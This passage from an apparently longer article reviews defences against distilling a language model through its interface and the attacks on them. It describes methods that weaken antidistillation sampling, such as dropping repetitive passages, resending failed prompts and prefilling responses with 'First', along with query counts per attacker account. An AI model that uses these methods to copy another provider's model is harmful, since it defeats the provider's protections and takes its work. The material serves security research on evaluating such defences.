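The formulas provide a harder test for other defences. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), introduced by Yash Savani and colleagues in 2025, steers a model towards words that should make a student's training less effective. Under ADS, a student that weighted all responses equally reached 34% accuracy on GSM8K, while one that reweighted them reached 52%, compared with about 57% without a defence. ADS also lowered the provider's own accuracy from 87% to 82%.

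Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) weakened ADS with even simpler methods in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* Their attacker deleted repetitive passages and resent prompts that had produced wrong answers. Using twice as many queries as prompts, the attacker almost cancelled the effect of the three weakest settings they tested. Some services let the client write the start of a response. When the attacker made every response begin with "First", the student gained about five more percentage points. A theorem that does not specify the interface could therefore become useless when a provider adds a feature.

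### Hiding in Plain Sight

A defence that leaves visible traces helps an attacker filter out the altered responses. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) therefore delete whole sentences from the model's written reasoning after it has produced an answer, and leave the final answer unchanged. They choose sentences that strongly influence later steps, especially plans, self-checks and expressions of doubt.

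The theorem limits how easily an observer can distinguish the shortened reasoning from the model's normal output. It assumes that each word depends only on the previous m words, and that any word can follow any sequence of m words. If the defence deletes k random passages, detectability is at most proportional to km. When the choice of passages depends on the prompt, the bound has an extra term for how much the deletions reveal about the prompt. The bound is probably weak for modern models, because each word can depend on thousands of earlier words.

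The theorem does not cover what any student model learns. The evidence on learning comes from experiments with four small students of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Hartman and colleagues also state the more ambitious goal of choosing the altered responses so that even the best training algorithm in a given set does badly. If that set contained every efficient algorithm, the goal would resemble a soundness condition, but they do not prove that their method achieves it.

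Deleting sentences also makes the reasoning worse for honest clients who read it. On one mathematics benchmark, deleting up to 20 sentences lowered an AI judge's rating of the reasoning from 4.62 to 3.00.

A provider could spare honest clients by altering only the responses it sends to suspicious users. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) does this by changing the style of the reasoning. It assumes that a detector has already identified the malicious users, so the hardest part of a security proof, showing that a detector can identify them, remains to be done.

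### Asymptotic and concrete security

An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as the size of the problem, n, grows. It may show that an attacker's chance of success becomes negligible without giving the n at which that chance falls below 1%. A deployed language model has one fixed size, so its provider needs concrete security, meaning a claim that no attacker with at most q queries and t computing steps succeeds with probability above β. Attacks with asymptotic guarantees can also be impractical at a fixed size. For example, the covert learner for decision trees would need far too many queries to copy the 20-question service.

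A cipher's designer can lengthen the key until the best known attack becomes impractical. Language models have no comparable setting. Adding parameters may make a model better at arithmetic, but it does not make arithmetic harder for a student model to learn.

Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a distillation defence should state the total number of queries, the number of different prompts the attacker has, and everything the interface accepts and returns. They set no limit on the attacker's own computing, but a proof based on a hard learning problem must limit that too. The provider would have to specify the attacker's starting model and the largest gain in skill it will allow.

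The security claim would also need realistic values for these quantities. Libon and colleagues suggest comparing what an attacker could afford with the cost of its next-best option, such as training a model from scratch. Another method is to base the values on honest use. If a defence spoils so many responses that an honest client needs an average of 1.5 attempts to get a correct answer, the claim should also allow the attacker 1.5 queries per prompt.

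The most important missing number is how many random examples a learner needs to acquire the skill. Suppose researchers had good reason to assume that no learner within the time limit could gain five points on a coding test from fewer than 50 million random examples. If the reduction lost nothing, the provider could safely answer just under 50 million of an attacker's queries. An attacker with 24,000 accounts could then make about 2,080 queries per account, three times the average in the February campaigns. But reductions usually lose something. If the learner in the proof needed 100 examples for each of the attacker's queries, the theorem would cover only 500,000 queries, or about 20 per account.

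Experiments already limit how strong such a theorem could be. Diao and colleagues trained a Llama student on at most about 150,000 ordinary responses, covering ten versions of each of some 15,000 problems, and its GSM8K score rose by 30 points. For a similar student and skill, a theorem that ruled out gains of ten points or more could only cover fewer than 150,000 queries in total, or about six for each of 24,000 accounts. A rival with a stronger model would learn less from the same responses, so the provider would need a separate bound for each starting model and each skill it wanted to protect.
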